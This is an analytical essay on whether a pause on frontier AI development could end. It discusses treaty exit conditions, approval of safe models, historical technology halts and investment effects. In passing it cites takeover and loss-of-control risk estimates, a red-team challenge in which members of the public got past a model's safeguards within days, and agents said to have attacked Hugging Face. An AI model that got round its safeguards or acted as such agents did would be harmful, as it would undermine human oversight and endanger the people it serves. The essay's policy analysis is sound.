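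The worry that such a halt could never end regains force if AI becomes so capable that the earlier tests stop being informative. Reed (2026) interviewed a researcher who heads a new non-profit called Resolution and expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks the companies' plans for controlling such models could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. One reason to expect a shift is that people can check the work of a system about as capable as they are, but have much more trouble checking the work of a far more capable one. If he is right, a step-by-step exit from the halt would work for a while and then get stuck at the most important step.

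Some supporters of a halt also expect that it would need to last a long time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei, in the post Lifland was replying to, puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping. He believes AI can be built safely, and says of his company that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

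A safety condition can stay unmet for two reasons, which opponents of a pause tend not to distinguish. AI may still be dangerous, in which case the condition is working as intended and lifting the halt would be a mistake. Or AI may have become safe enough without anyone being able to tell, in which case the condition is badly designed. Which reason seems more likely depends heavily on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, which would make a long halt mostly a waste. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if there is no regulation, which would make a long halt mostly protective.

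Better evidence also can't meet conditions that aren't about safety. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for strong public buy-in as well as scientific consensus, and according to Tegmark, its signatories had quite different reasons for signing. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was mainly worried about losing control of AI. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. A perfect safety case would satisfy Mullen but might not change the others' minds.

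An exit condition based on a narrow test for catastrophic risk is much easier to meet than one based on whether AI will be good for society. Ball said he would not be particularly concerned if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to find, nine to nil, that a plausible next model was not. But he thought a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block the same model if asked whether it could eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen.

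### How earlier treaties end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how to exit an international halt in more detail than any of the proposals do. Finke imagines a treaty that caps the compute anyone may use to train a model. The NATO countries and China have signed it, and some states outside it can also develop frontier AI, though they are less capable. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. The parties would leave the halt by raising the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would amount to ending the treaty.

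Finke looked at how comparable treaties on weapons and the environment deal with their own endings.

| Treaty | Planned duration | How a state can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least about 14 years | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea withdrew in 2003; many members do not recognise this |
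| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | Notice, after four years | Nobody has left |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 15 years, extendable by five | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Later treaties replaced it, and the last of them has expired |
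| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, after three years | The United States gave notice twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left |

None of these treaties has criteria for ending it as a whole once it has achieved its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no clause that ends it once germ warfare is no longer a danger. The drafters wrote mostly about what happens when one state wants to leave early.

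An opponent of a pause can fairly conclude that "until AI is safe" would be a new kind of condition for such a treaty, and that governments have no practice in deciding when it has been met. But every treaty in the table gives its members some way out. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons lacks criteria for ending the ban because few governments wanted to have those weapons again. Most governments that signed an AI treaty would want advanced AI eventually, so they would have a motive to specify how the halt ends.

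Under the general law of treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree, even without a termination clause. It is much harder for a single state to leave. It can cite a fundamental change of circumstances only if nobody foresaw the change and the original circumstances were an essential basis for signing. Finke thinks the most likely such change for an AI treaty is that a state outside it gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

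### Finke's four criteria

Finke compares seven types of exit condition against four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have been dealt with, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper and opponents of AI try to prolong the halt. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition holds and trusts the evidence. Preservation of sovereignty means a government has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI. Finke expects a government without one to be more likely to break the treaty. Precedent is whether the condition has worked in earlier treaties.

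These criteria often conflict. The clearest conflict is between accuracy and verifiability, because anything simple enough to check beyond dispute tends to miss part of the risk. Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| What ends or loosens the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
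|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the treaty itself | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| One state's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
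| A condition that the parties specify later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and they are not entirely consistent. For a treaty with no exit condition, Finke rates precedent as low in the text but medium in the table. The high rating for the verifiability of an absence of incidents also seems generous, since Finke admits that it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system, its user or its maker. One database listed 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. At that rate, a halt that required a year without any incident would never end, and anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause an incident.

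A fixed time limit is easy to check and familiar to diplomats, but it expires regardless of the risk. Developers who are confident that the halt will lapse can also spend its last year preparing for rapid development afterward. The halt could instead last until a global AI project is set up, which might allow a more careful balance between development and safety research. But if a particular country has to join before the halt can end, that country can veto ending it.

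Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand what AI might do, is the only type of condition to get a high mark for accuracy. Finke calls how to judge such progress an open problem, so the high mark reflects what a well-designed condition could achieve, not any existing one.

One option is for the signatories to ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. But a government that cares more about unemployment, or is willing to take more risk, may reject the council's estimate and resent having to abide by it. Alternatively, the council could judge whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. The list might include building a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings, and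 building a model with mathematical limits on the harm it can do, though many developers treat the second problem as intractable.

The list could also include a practical test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people managed it within five days.

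If the treaty had made the private test its exit condition, the parties would have raised the cap based on a result that soon collapsed. People who call a pause a ban worry that exit conditions are too hard to meet, but a condition based on tests can equally be too easy. Making the tests tougher and longer would address this, but it would also delay the end of the halt.

None of the four criteria directly addresses whether a condition can be met. Accuracy covers part of this, because a condition that prolongs a halt after AI has become safe is inaccurate. But if safe superintelligence is impossible, even a perfectly accurate condition would never be met. Signatories who took the danger seriously would presumably want the halt to continue then, and would have little reason to complain that their pause had become a ban.

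### What happens if the parties never agree?

Finke's proposed treaty would not set a safety condition in advance. It would run for five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could either agree to extend the treaty by two years or terminate it. Any state could withdraw on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

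The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would instead impose restrictions from the first day and leave only the exit conditions for later, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

Postponing them also addresses another of Ball's worries. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that early regulation could lock in a bad arrangement, because nobody yet knows what advanced systems will be like. His example was learning on the job. If future models do this by keeping a very long record of what they have seen, regulators can treat them much like today's models. If they instead change their own weights as they work, a safety test from last month may no longer apply. Anyone writing the exit condition today would have to guess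 which it will be, while an organisation with five years to work would know more.

Suppose the treaty takes effect on 1 January 2028, but the parties reject every condition the organisation proposes and cannot agree on an extension. The treaty then ends with its five-year term, on 31 December 2032. If they agree on the extension but not on the conditions, it ends two years later. Finke does not provide for a second extension.

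Under this design, a deadlock ends the halt, whereas under a conditional prohibition the halt continues. So even if nobody can ever show that AI is safe, a halt with a safety condition need not be permanent, because its drafters can decide in advance what happens if nobody can tell whether AI is safe.

A government that wants to resume development can reject every proposal for five years, and the cap will then expire however dangerous AI still is. In that case the halt ends by a fixed time limit, which Finke rates low for accuracy, the criterion Finke puts first. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity seems out of reach. This would make obstruction harder, but the states left out would have less reason to sign.

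The treaty could become open-ended only if the parties agreed on conditions for lifting the cap. If they adopted demanding conditions in 2032, the cap would stay in place until someone met them. But every party would have accepted those conditions after five years of research, and each could still use the withdrawal clause.

Finke proposes four months' notice so that members could win a race against a state outside the treaty. Such a state might acquire enough chips to match the leading members and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

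### Who gives permission to start again?

Finke's organisation would propose the conditions, but somebody would also have to decide whether a particular AI system met them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving a further step once it is safe enough (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). Unlike a ban, which needs only red-lighting, a halt that is to end because of evidence about safety also needs green-lighting.

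Enforcing a ban and approving a training run require different kinds of institution. To enforce a ban, inspectors have to find out whether a large training run is going on. They can count chips and measure electricity use without understanding how the model works. To approve a run, evaluators have to judge whether the resulting model will be safe, and for that they may need the developer's training methods, test results and some of its most valuable secrets.

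Carlsmith thinks this is manageable within one country. A company would submit a safety case to a government regulator that builds no AI itself. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe. The regulator's staff would keep the company's secrets from its competitors. Aviation and medicine already work roughly like this. For example, the US aviation regulator can certify an aeroplane without having built one.

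The same arrangement is harder to make work between rival powers because there is no neutral regulator. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve its next model. If some of the evaluators are Chinese, or might secretly work for China, American officials will assume that whatever they hand over will reach Beijing. China would have the same worry about its own models.

A leak would also shorten the halt. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because fewer people would be working on it with fewer chips. But methods stolen from the safety review could give a secret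 project some of that progress without doing the research itself.

Carlsmith sees several ways around this problem but is not very happy with any of them. The parties could share their methods openly, but this would require the leading country to give up much of its lead. They could find more neutral evaluators, or use AI to check a safety case without revealing its contents. Or one coalition could impose the halt on its rivals and approve only its own projects. That would remove the need for a shared evaluator, but it would concentrate power in a way that worries Carlsmith more than most other dangers of a halt.

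A halt could also have no process for approving safe systems. Carlsmith grants that this would be simpler to set up and might be worth it if further progress were extremely dangerous. Some supporters of a halt would leave the question of restarting until the situation is stable. Carlsmith objects that it may not stay stable for long. He thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could keep anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades. If the halt fails in its fifth year and nobody has worked out how to approve a safe system, development resumes without any approvals.

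Opponents fear a halt that works perfectly and never ends because nobody can show that AI is safe. Carlsmith thinks the halt is more likely to weaken over time, leaving a choice between an orderly exit and a disorderly one. That seems the better guess for an international halt. A domestic halt is easier to enforce and could more easily outlast its purpose, though a government could also give the power of approval to a regulator whose secrets are reasonably safe.

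Carlsmith prefers a series of approvals to one long pause followed by one decision. The restraints would continue to apply at each new level of capability, much as some AI companies promise in their own policies. The standard for approval could also change. If unapproved projects were catching up, evaluators might reasonably accept a somewhat weaker safety case from a careful developer than they would have a year earlier.

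For the same reason, he thinks it is a mistake to insist on formal proof or near-total consensus. People face other dangers while they wait, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and safe superintelligence might reduce them. He uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year for the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On that measure, waiting another year is clearly worth it if the extra safety research would cut the risk from AI by two percentage points, but if it would cut the risk by only a hundredth of a point, waiting adds more danger than it removes, even though nobody has proved the AI is safe.

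An evaluator who followed this rule could lift a halt while some risk remained, without having a finished superintelligence to examine. The evaluator would still need an estimate of how fast the risk was falling, and experts who disagree about the size of the risk will probably disagree about that too. Governments would therefore have to decide whose estimate to use.

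## Do temporary halts on a technology tend to become permanent?

Governments can extend a halt past its end date or keep it in force after its exit condition is met. People who say that a pause on AI would in practice be a ban often expect this, and they point to nuclear power, human cloning and other technologies. Some halts on those technologies became permanent, while others ended within months or a few years.

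### Barnett's three routes to an indefinite halt

Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that society might halt advanced AI indefinitely, and he put the chance at between 10% and 50%. By an indefinite halt he meant legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market and have no fixed, predictable end, though they could still end eventually. This wide range is his personal judgement. He was less sure what to think of a brief pause.

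Barnett saw three ways an indefinite halt could come about. Governments could write one into law because they feared AI in general, much as many have done with human cloning. They could announce a temporary halt and then keep extending it. Or they could leave AI development legal but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone could go ahead, which is roughly how he saw nuclear power in the United States.

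Only repeated extension turns a pause into a ban, since governments can take the other two routes without pausing first. But Barnett thought asking for a pause could make any of these outcomes more likely, because its advocates do not control what happens next. People who fear for their jobs, or who like things as they are, could take over the cause and defend the halt for their own reasons.

He expected governments to extend a temporary halt by default. One reason was that it is hard to prove an AI system is safe when the main worry is that it hides its intentions. Another was that unused chips and ideas would pile up during the halt, so capabilities could jump almost overnight when development restarted. A government that foresaw the jump might extend the halt to avoid it, which would make the next jump larger. The halt could therefore become harder to lift over time, unlike most emergency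 measures, which become easier to lift as people calm down.

The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic, writing that past efforts to restrain big changes have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". When readers asked for examples, one reply named nuclear energy as the classic case. Another reader objected that the United States has 94 operating reactors and China 63, and the response was that the potential was vastly larger. Both points can be true, since a technology can be widely used and still be far less common than it would have been without restrictions. But "blocked" is then a matter of degree, and using the word this way doesn't distinguish delaying a technology from preventing it permanently.

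### Six halts

| Halt | Start | Stated purpose | Exit condition | End | Why it ended, or did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, worldwide | July 1974 | Assess the hazards of splicing genes between organisms | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | February 1975 | Scientists agreed on precautions |
| Nuclear tests by the US, the UK and the Soviet Union | November 1958 | Make room for talks on a test ban | One year at first, then informal | September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
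| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Weigh the risks and benefits | A new federal policy | December 2017 | The government adopted a review procedure |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | March 2011 | Review safety after the Fukushima accident | Three months | None | Parliament made the closures permanent that summer |
| Human cloning in California | January 1998 | Study the medical, ethical and social questions | Five years | None | Legislators made the ban on cloning people permanent in 2002 |
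| US trials of heritable genome editing | December 2015 | Keep regulators from considering such trials | The end of the budget year | None by 2025 | Congress renewed the rule every year |

### Halts that ended

The recombinant DNA moratorium began with a published letter in which the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to loosen them a few years later, as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great.

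This halt was unusually easy to end because the scientists who had stopped work wanted to start again and also decided when it was safe to do so. A council of AI company heads with the same power would probably end a pause quickly too, but not necessarily when it was safe.

Politicians have also let such halts end. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month halt on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in the city, which affected Harvard and MIT, and later extended it by three months. After a panel of residents studied the question, the council let the work proceed in February 1977 under a local safety law.

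In January 2012, 39 researchers who were making bird flu spread more easily between mammals also announced a 60-day pause. It lasted a year before they ended it. Barnett is right that temporary halts often overrun, but an overrun is poor evidence that a halt will become permanent, because many organisations underestimate how long it takes to write rules.

The gain-of-function pause covered new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It had no set end date and was to last until the government had a new policy, which took officials a little over three years to write. Well before the pause ended, the National Institutes of Health let about half of the 21 affected projects continue. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would also last until officials finish a set of rules.

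In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, again until a new policy was in place. It was the third halt for virologists since 2012. A field can be interrupted repeatedly without ever being banned, and the prospect of repeated interruptions might discourage a company from spending billions on a data centre almost as much as a ban would.

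Barnett also lists a halt that ended because a company produced evidence. In November 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration told the genetic testing company 23andMe to stop selling health reports until it had shown that they were accurate. The agency approved one test in 2015 and a broader set in 2017. Accuracy is much easier to demonstrate than the safety of a superintelligence, but the case shows that a regulator can lift a halt once it receives the evidence it asked for.

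Barnett counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among the halts that became permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sequence of events doesn't fit this very well. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated. President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume, but it did not. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The moratorium had collapsed by the time governments separately negotiated the 1963 treaty, which came after a period of very heavy testing. The treaty was also narrower than the moratorium, since it left underground tests legal.

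A later moratorium supports Barnett's argument much better. In 1992, Congress halted US nuclear tests for nine months. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and the United States went more than 30 years without another explosive test. The Cold War was over, and weapons scientists could learn much from computer simulations instead, so few people in government felt much need to resume testing.

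### Halts that lasted

Germany is Barnett's main example of repeated extension. Three days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a plan to let German reactors run longer. The seven oldest were to shut down for three months while experts reviewed the safety of every plant. The experts reported in May that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been, but parliament still voted to phase out nuclear power. The seven reactors never restarted, and neither did an eighth that was already out of service. Germany's last three plants closed in April 2023.

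A fairly reassuring safety review did not end the halt, which should worry supporters of an AI pause. By the summer of 2011, the argument was no longer mainly about the review's result. If AI evaluators reported after six months that the next generation of models was safe enough, legislators could ignore them in the same way.

But Germany had been planning to give up nuclear power long before the accident. A 2002 law had set out a phase-out, and Merkel's coalition had postponed it only in autumn 2010, despite strong public opposition. The three-month halt mostly returned the country to its earlier course. A pause on AI would not follow an existing plan to abolish the technology unless legislators had first passed something like the permanent half of the Sanders–Casar bill.

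Most governments never tried a temporary halt on human cloning. After Dolly the sheep's birth became public in 1997, many European countries signed an agreement with no end date against cloning people. This is Barnett's route through explicit law. Because these measures were bans from the beginning, they provide little evidence about whether pauses become permanent.

California and Israel are more informative because they did set end dates. California passed a five-year moratorium on human cloning to allow time for study. An advisory committee recommended a ban, and legislators adopted one shortly before the moratorium would have lapsed. For the same reason, Israel banned human cloning and heritable genetic changes for five years from 1999, and it renewed the ban in 2004 and 2009. The end dates had little effect in either place, since hardly anyone with influence wanted cloned children.

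Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in a way their descendants would inherit, is the case closest in wording to some of the AI proposals. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 said that clinical use would be irresponsible until the safety issues had been resolved and there was broad societal consensus. The *Statement on Superintelligence* set almost the same two conditions ten years later. In 2023, the organisers of the third summit still considered clinical use unacceptable.

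Part of the explanation is that the technique was still unsafe, as the halt's supporters would expect. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison. His carelessness strengthened the case for waiting. The technique has not yet become clearly safe, so nobody can tell from this record whether governments would lift the restrictions if it did.

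The American rule is a more direct test of repeated extension. Congress uses a clause in the yearly spending law to forbid the Food and Drug Administration to consider trials involving heritable editing. The clause would lapse if legislators did nothing. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee put it back within two weeks. Renewal is easy because legislators have to pass a spending law anyway and few lobbyists object. An end date on an AI pause would similarly do little to keep it temporary if Congress could renew the pause by copying a paragraph from the previous year's spending law.

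### Halts that end on paper

Barnett's third route, through strict rules, is harder to test because people disagree about why a legal technology fails to spread. US nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, which he attributes partly to regulators who could keep tightening the rules. But electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and natural gas became cheap. Two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. Their opening is evidence against a literal ban, but the delay and overrun are fairly good evidence that building a reactor in the United States had become very unattractive.

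Genetically modified crops in Europe are a better test, since a formal halt did come first. In June 1999, five EU governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the crops. The rules took effect in April 2004, and the pause on imports ended the next month, when the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn. Dozens of import approvals followed. But twenty years later, the only modified crop that EU farmers could grow commercially was a maize first approved in 1998, so the halt was close to a ban for plant breeders.

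The Sanders–Casar bill could produce the same split, because each company would still need a charter and an approval after the pause ended. The number of systems approved, and how quickly, would therefore be a better measure of whether such a pause has really ended than the day the regulator opens.

California has one of the oldest conditional prohibitions on a technology. Since 1976, the state has forbidden new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently. In 2025, the condition was still unmet and the law still applied. Wisconsin adopted a similar condition in 1983. It went unmet there too, but legislators repealed the law in 2016 because they had come to think that new reactors might be useful.

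The wording of an exit condition does not determine how long a halt lasts. Two states had much the same condition, and the same federal government failed to satisfy it, but one state ended its halt by an ordinary vote. That vote came only after 33 years, so the halt would count as indefinite by Barnett's definition.

### What separates the two groups

In the halts that ended, influential people wanted to resume and could say what resuming would require. Molecular biologists wanted safe laboratories, virologists wanted a review procedure, and the Soviet government wanted better bombs. Where halts lasted, the people who wanted to resume were few or weak, and they faced objections that no technical fix could answer, such as the view that cloning a person is wrong even if the child is healthy.

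Substitutes mattered too, because it is easier to do without a technology when something else does most of the same job. Germany could burn coal and gas while it built wind farms. American weapons scientists had simulations, and couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can often have their embryos screened instead of edited.

A small group can be enough to get a restriction lifted if its members are rich. Opponents of AI regulation often cite Britain's red flag laws, which once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. John Q (2026) points out in *The red flag (not that one)* that the laws were a response to steam traction engines, which might frighten horses, and that the flag was no longer required after 1878. Wealthy car owners and manufacturers hastened the repeal of the remaining rules in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars. Britain later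 went too far in removing restrictions. It abolished all speed limits for cars in 1931, then brought one back for built-up areas in 1935, after more than 7,000 people had died on the roads in a year.

Frontier AI shares some features with technologies whose halts ended and some with technologies whose halts became permanent. A halt would be hard to maintain because the companies that build frontier AI are rich and well connected, its potential uses are enormous, and rival governments want it. But objections about human dignity or the loss of work would remain even if the technology passed every safety test. The pressure to resume seems stronger than these objections during a short halt. This is less clear for a long halt, because companies that have not built a frontier model for ten years will have less money for lobbying.

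This evidence doesn't establish how often temporary halts become permanent. Barnett lists three halts that ended quickly and three that became permanent. Even if those six were a random sample of all halts in history, the true share that become permanent could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Counting the 1958 test moratorium among the halts that ended quickly, as its history suggests, lowers the share in the list that became permanent from a half to a third.

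The cases are not a random sample, either. Writers on both sides pick examples they have heard of, and people hear more about Germany's nuclear exit than about a 60-day pause on flu experiments. There is also no obvious way to count cases, since human cloning could be one case or several dozen national laws, most of which were never temporary. The cases help explain how temporary halts become permanent and what prevents it, but they can't be used to estimate how likely this is for AI.

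### Could the money disappear?

A pause might also outlast its legal end because investors had gone elsewhere. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) starts from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers use more compute. On this view, falling computing prices and growing investment drive progress. Investment can grow quickly, but it depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. wolajacy expects momentum to be hard to restart once lost, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a period when funders lose interest in AI. Only cheaper chips would then drive progress.

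Even if a government lifted the halt on the promised day, companies might still be unable to raise the money for a large training run.

Momentum can reverse quickly. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), an early-stage investor describes AI shares falling steeply in November even though, from what he sees, capabilities are improving sharply. Each buyer had relied on the next one to push prices higher, he writes, and such a chain "unwinds quickly" once it ends. The crash happened without an industry-wide halt to AI development. Cahn blames it on unsustainable spending on data centres and does not think AI itself is in trouble.

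How long a funding collapse would set AI back depends on how fast chips and training methods improve. Suppose companies come out of a halt able to spend only a tenth as much as before on their largest training runs. By Barnett's figure, the price of computation has halved every two to three years. If it halves every two and a half years, cheaper chips alone would take about eight years to make up for the smaller budgets. But wolajacy's two forces don't include better training methods. If these also keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the estimate Carlsmith cites, the recovery takes less than two years. If they improve at a quarter of that speed because fewer people are working on them, it takes a little over four.

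Those figures show only when companies could repeat their last run before the halt. Progress would still be behind where it would have been without the halt, but a delay of two to eight years is not permanent. The existing data centres would also remain. If their owners went bankrupt, creditors would probably rent out the chips cheaply instead of scrapping them.

Past AI winters give the argument some support. Funders cut back in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and each time they took years to return. But they left because AI had disappointed them. During a pause that allowed the use of existing systems, companies would keep selling a product that worked. The internet after the crash of 2000 may be the better comparison. The Nasdaq share index took 15 years to regain its peak, while the number of people online grew throughout.

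The design of a pause also affects whether it becomes permanent. If investors expect it to end in six months, they can estimate the cost and wait. If they expect six months to become ten years, they will pull out immediately, and the industry will be weaker when renewal is debated. Barnett's prediction could therefore be partly self-fulfilling. A halt that also barred companies from running their current models, as the precursor ban in the Sanders–Casar bill might, would be worse still because it would cut off their income.

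### Would people forget to start again?

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace writes that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are "probably not going to forget about it". She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. The note is short and quickly written, and she acknowledges that she may be missing something.

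Grace also objects to the assumption that people today must act because later generations will be less capable of deciding. If voters in 2045 still want a halt, they may know something that people in 2026 do not. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a long halt as a mistake by definition. It is weaker in the German case, where the closures went ahead even though the safety review was fairly reassuring, but German voters might answer that they had considered more than the review.

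Barnett's own reasoning partly supports her. He argued that any country that broke a global halt could become incredibly rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though the temptation there is far smaller. He concluded that holding a halt for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. Governments might well let the halt lapse rather than create one, in which case these pressures would usually end a halt before it became permanent.

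Barnett and Grace disagree partly because they use different time scales. A 15-year halt with no predictable end would be indefinite by Barnett's definition but hardly the "extremely long time" that Grace has in mind, so both could be right about the same halt.

The incentive to resume could also be weaker under a global halt than under a national one. A reader of Hanson's post noted that past blocks on technology were regional, so people could see abroad what they were missing. Under a global pause, no country would offer that comparison. The pressure from rivals that ended the test moratorium in 1961 would also be weaker, at least as long as every government believed the others were complying. People would still have evidence that AI was valuable, but only from forecasts and the models they already had.

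An actual halt would support Barnett's view if legislators renewed it after their appointed evaluators reported that it had achieved its purpose, or if the groups defending it had mostly stopped talking about safety. Renewal because a stated danger remained would be weak evidence, since both Barnett and Grace could expect that. Grace's view would gain support if companies kept their research teams together and continued lobbying for a restart, or if governments began to loosen the rules before the deadline. A single company stopping and restarting is weak evidence for either view, because its competitors pressure it to restart.

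The fall in AI shares that Cahn describes already partly tests the investment argument. If capabilities keep improving and investment recovers within a year or two, investors are responding more to the technology than to market sentiment. If investment stays low for many years while the systems get better and companies earn more from them, wolajacy will have been right about momentum, and even a short pause would carry a risk that setting an end date could not remove.

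## What could be achieved during a pause?

A permanent ban on superintelligence works for as long as it holds, so its supporters need no plan for the years that follow. Supporters of a pause expect development to resume, and if nobody has learned or built anything useful by then, the pause will mostly have postponed the same danger. Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the abilities to develop AI safely and to judge how risky it is. A pause is a form of restraint, and most of its value comes from progress on safety and risk assessment while it lasts.

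### Patel's challenge to Sanders

In September 2026, Senator Sanders posted on X calling for an immediate pause and cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Patel replied that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He asked, "Pause to do what?", and wrote that pausing might be important at some point, but that anyone who proposes it should have a clear story about the purpose.

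Patel expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors. He would support a pause to make sure that the systems about to start it were "well monitored, robustly aligned, and capable enough to align their successors". This condition is less demanding than it sounds, because the systems would do some of the alignment work themselves. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets out the hope that the first AIs people rely on for this work will improve their own alignment and wisdom, so people don't have to make them perfect first.

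He opposed pausing immediately because he thought a global pause would be difficult to sustain and computing infrastructure would keep accumulating while it lasted. Barnett also worried about this build-up, known as an overhang, because capabilities could jump once development restarted.

The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times greater after a ten-year pause. At that rate, it grows by about 32% during a one-year pause and 74% during a two-year pause. Companies could increase their computing power faster than that by stockpiling chips, but investors would have to pay for them, and wolajacy expects a pause to end the investment boom. Companies would still buy some chips to serve customers,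 but anyone who predicts that a short pause would cause both a huge overhang and an AI winter has to explain how the two could happen together.

Sanders's bill contains an answer to Patel, since it would pause development until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* (2026), which discusses the bill's early summary, estimates that setting these up would take many months. But officials can hire staff and write rules while companies continue training models. To justify a pause, Sanders also has to claim that humans could lose control of AI before the officials finish.

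During a pause, AI companies could build safeguards they have already agreed are necessary. A letter to the heads of these companies from the Office of Senator Sanders quotes their own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling whenever scaling outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures. OpenAI said in 2025 that if capabilities reached a certain level, it would halt further development until strong safeguards were in place.

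Lifland sees a diplomatic purpose for a pause. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is the kind of clear story Patel asked for, and it includes a fallback.

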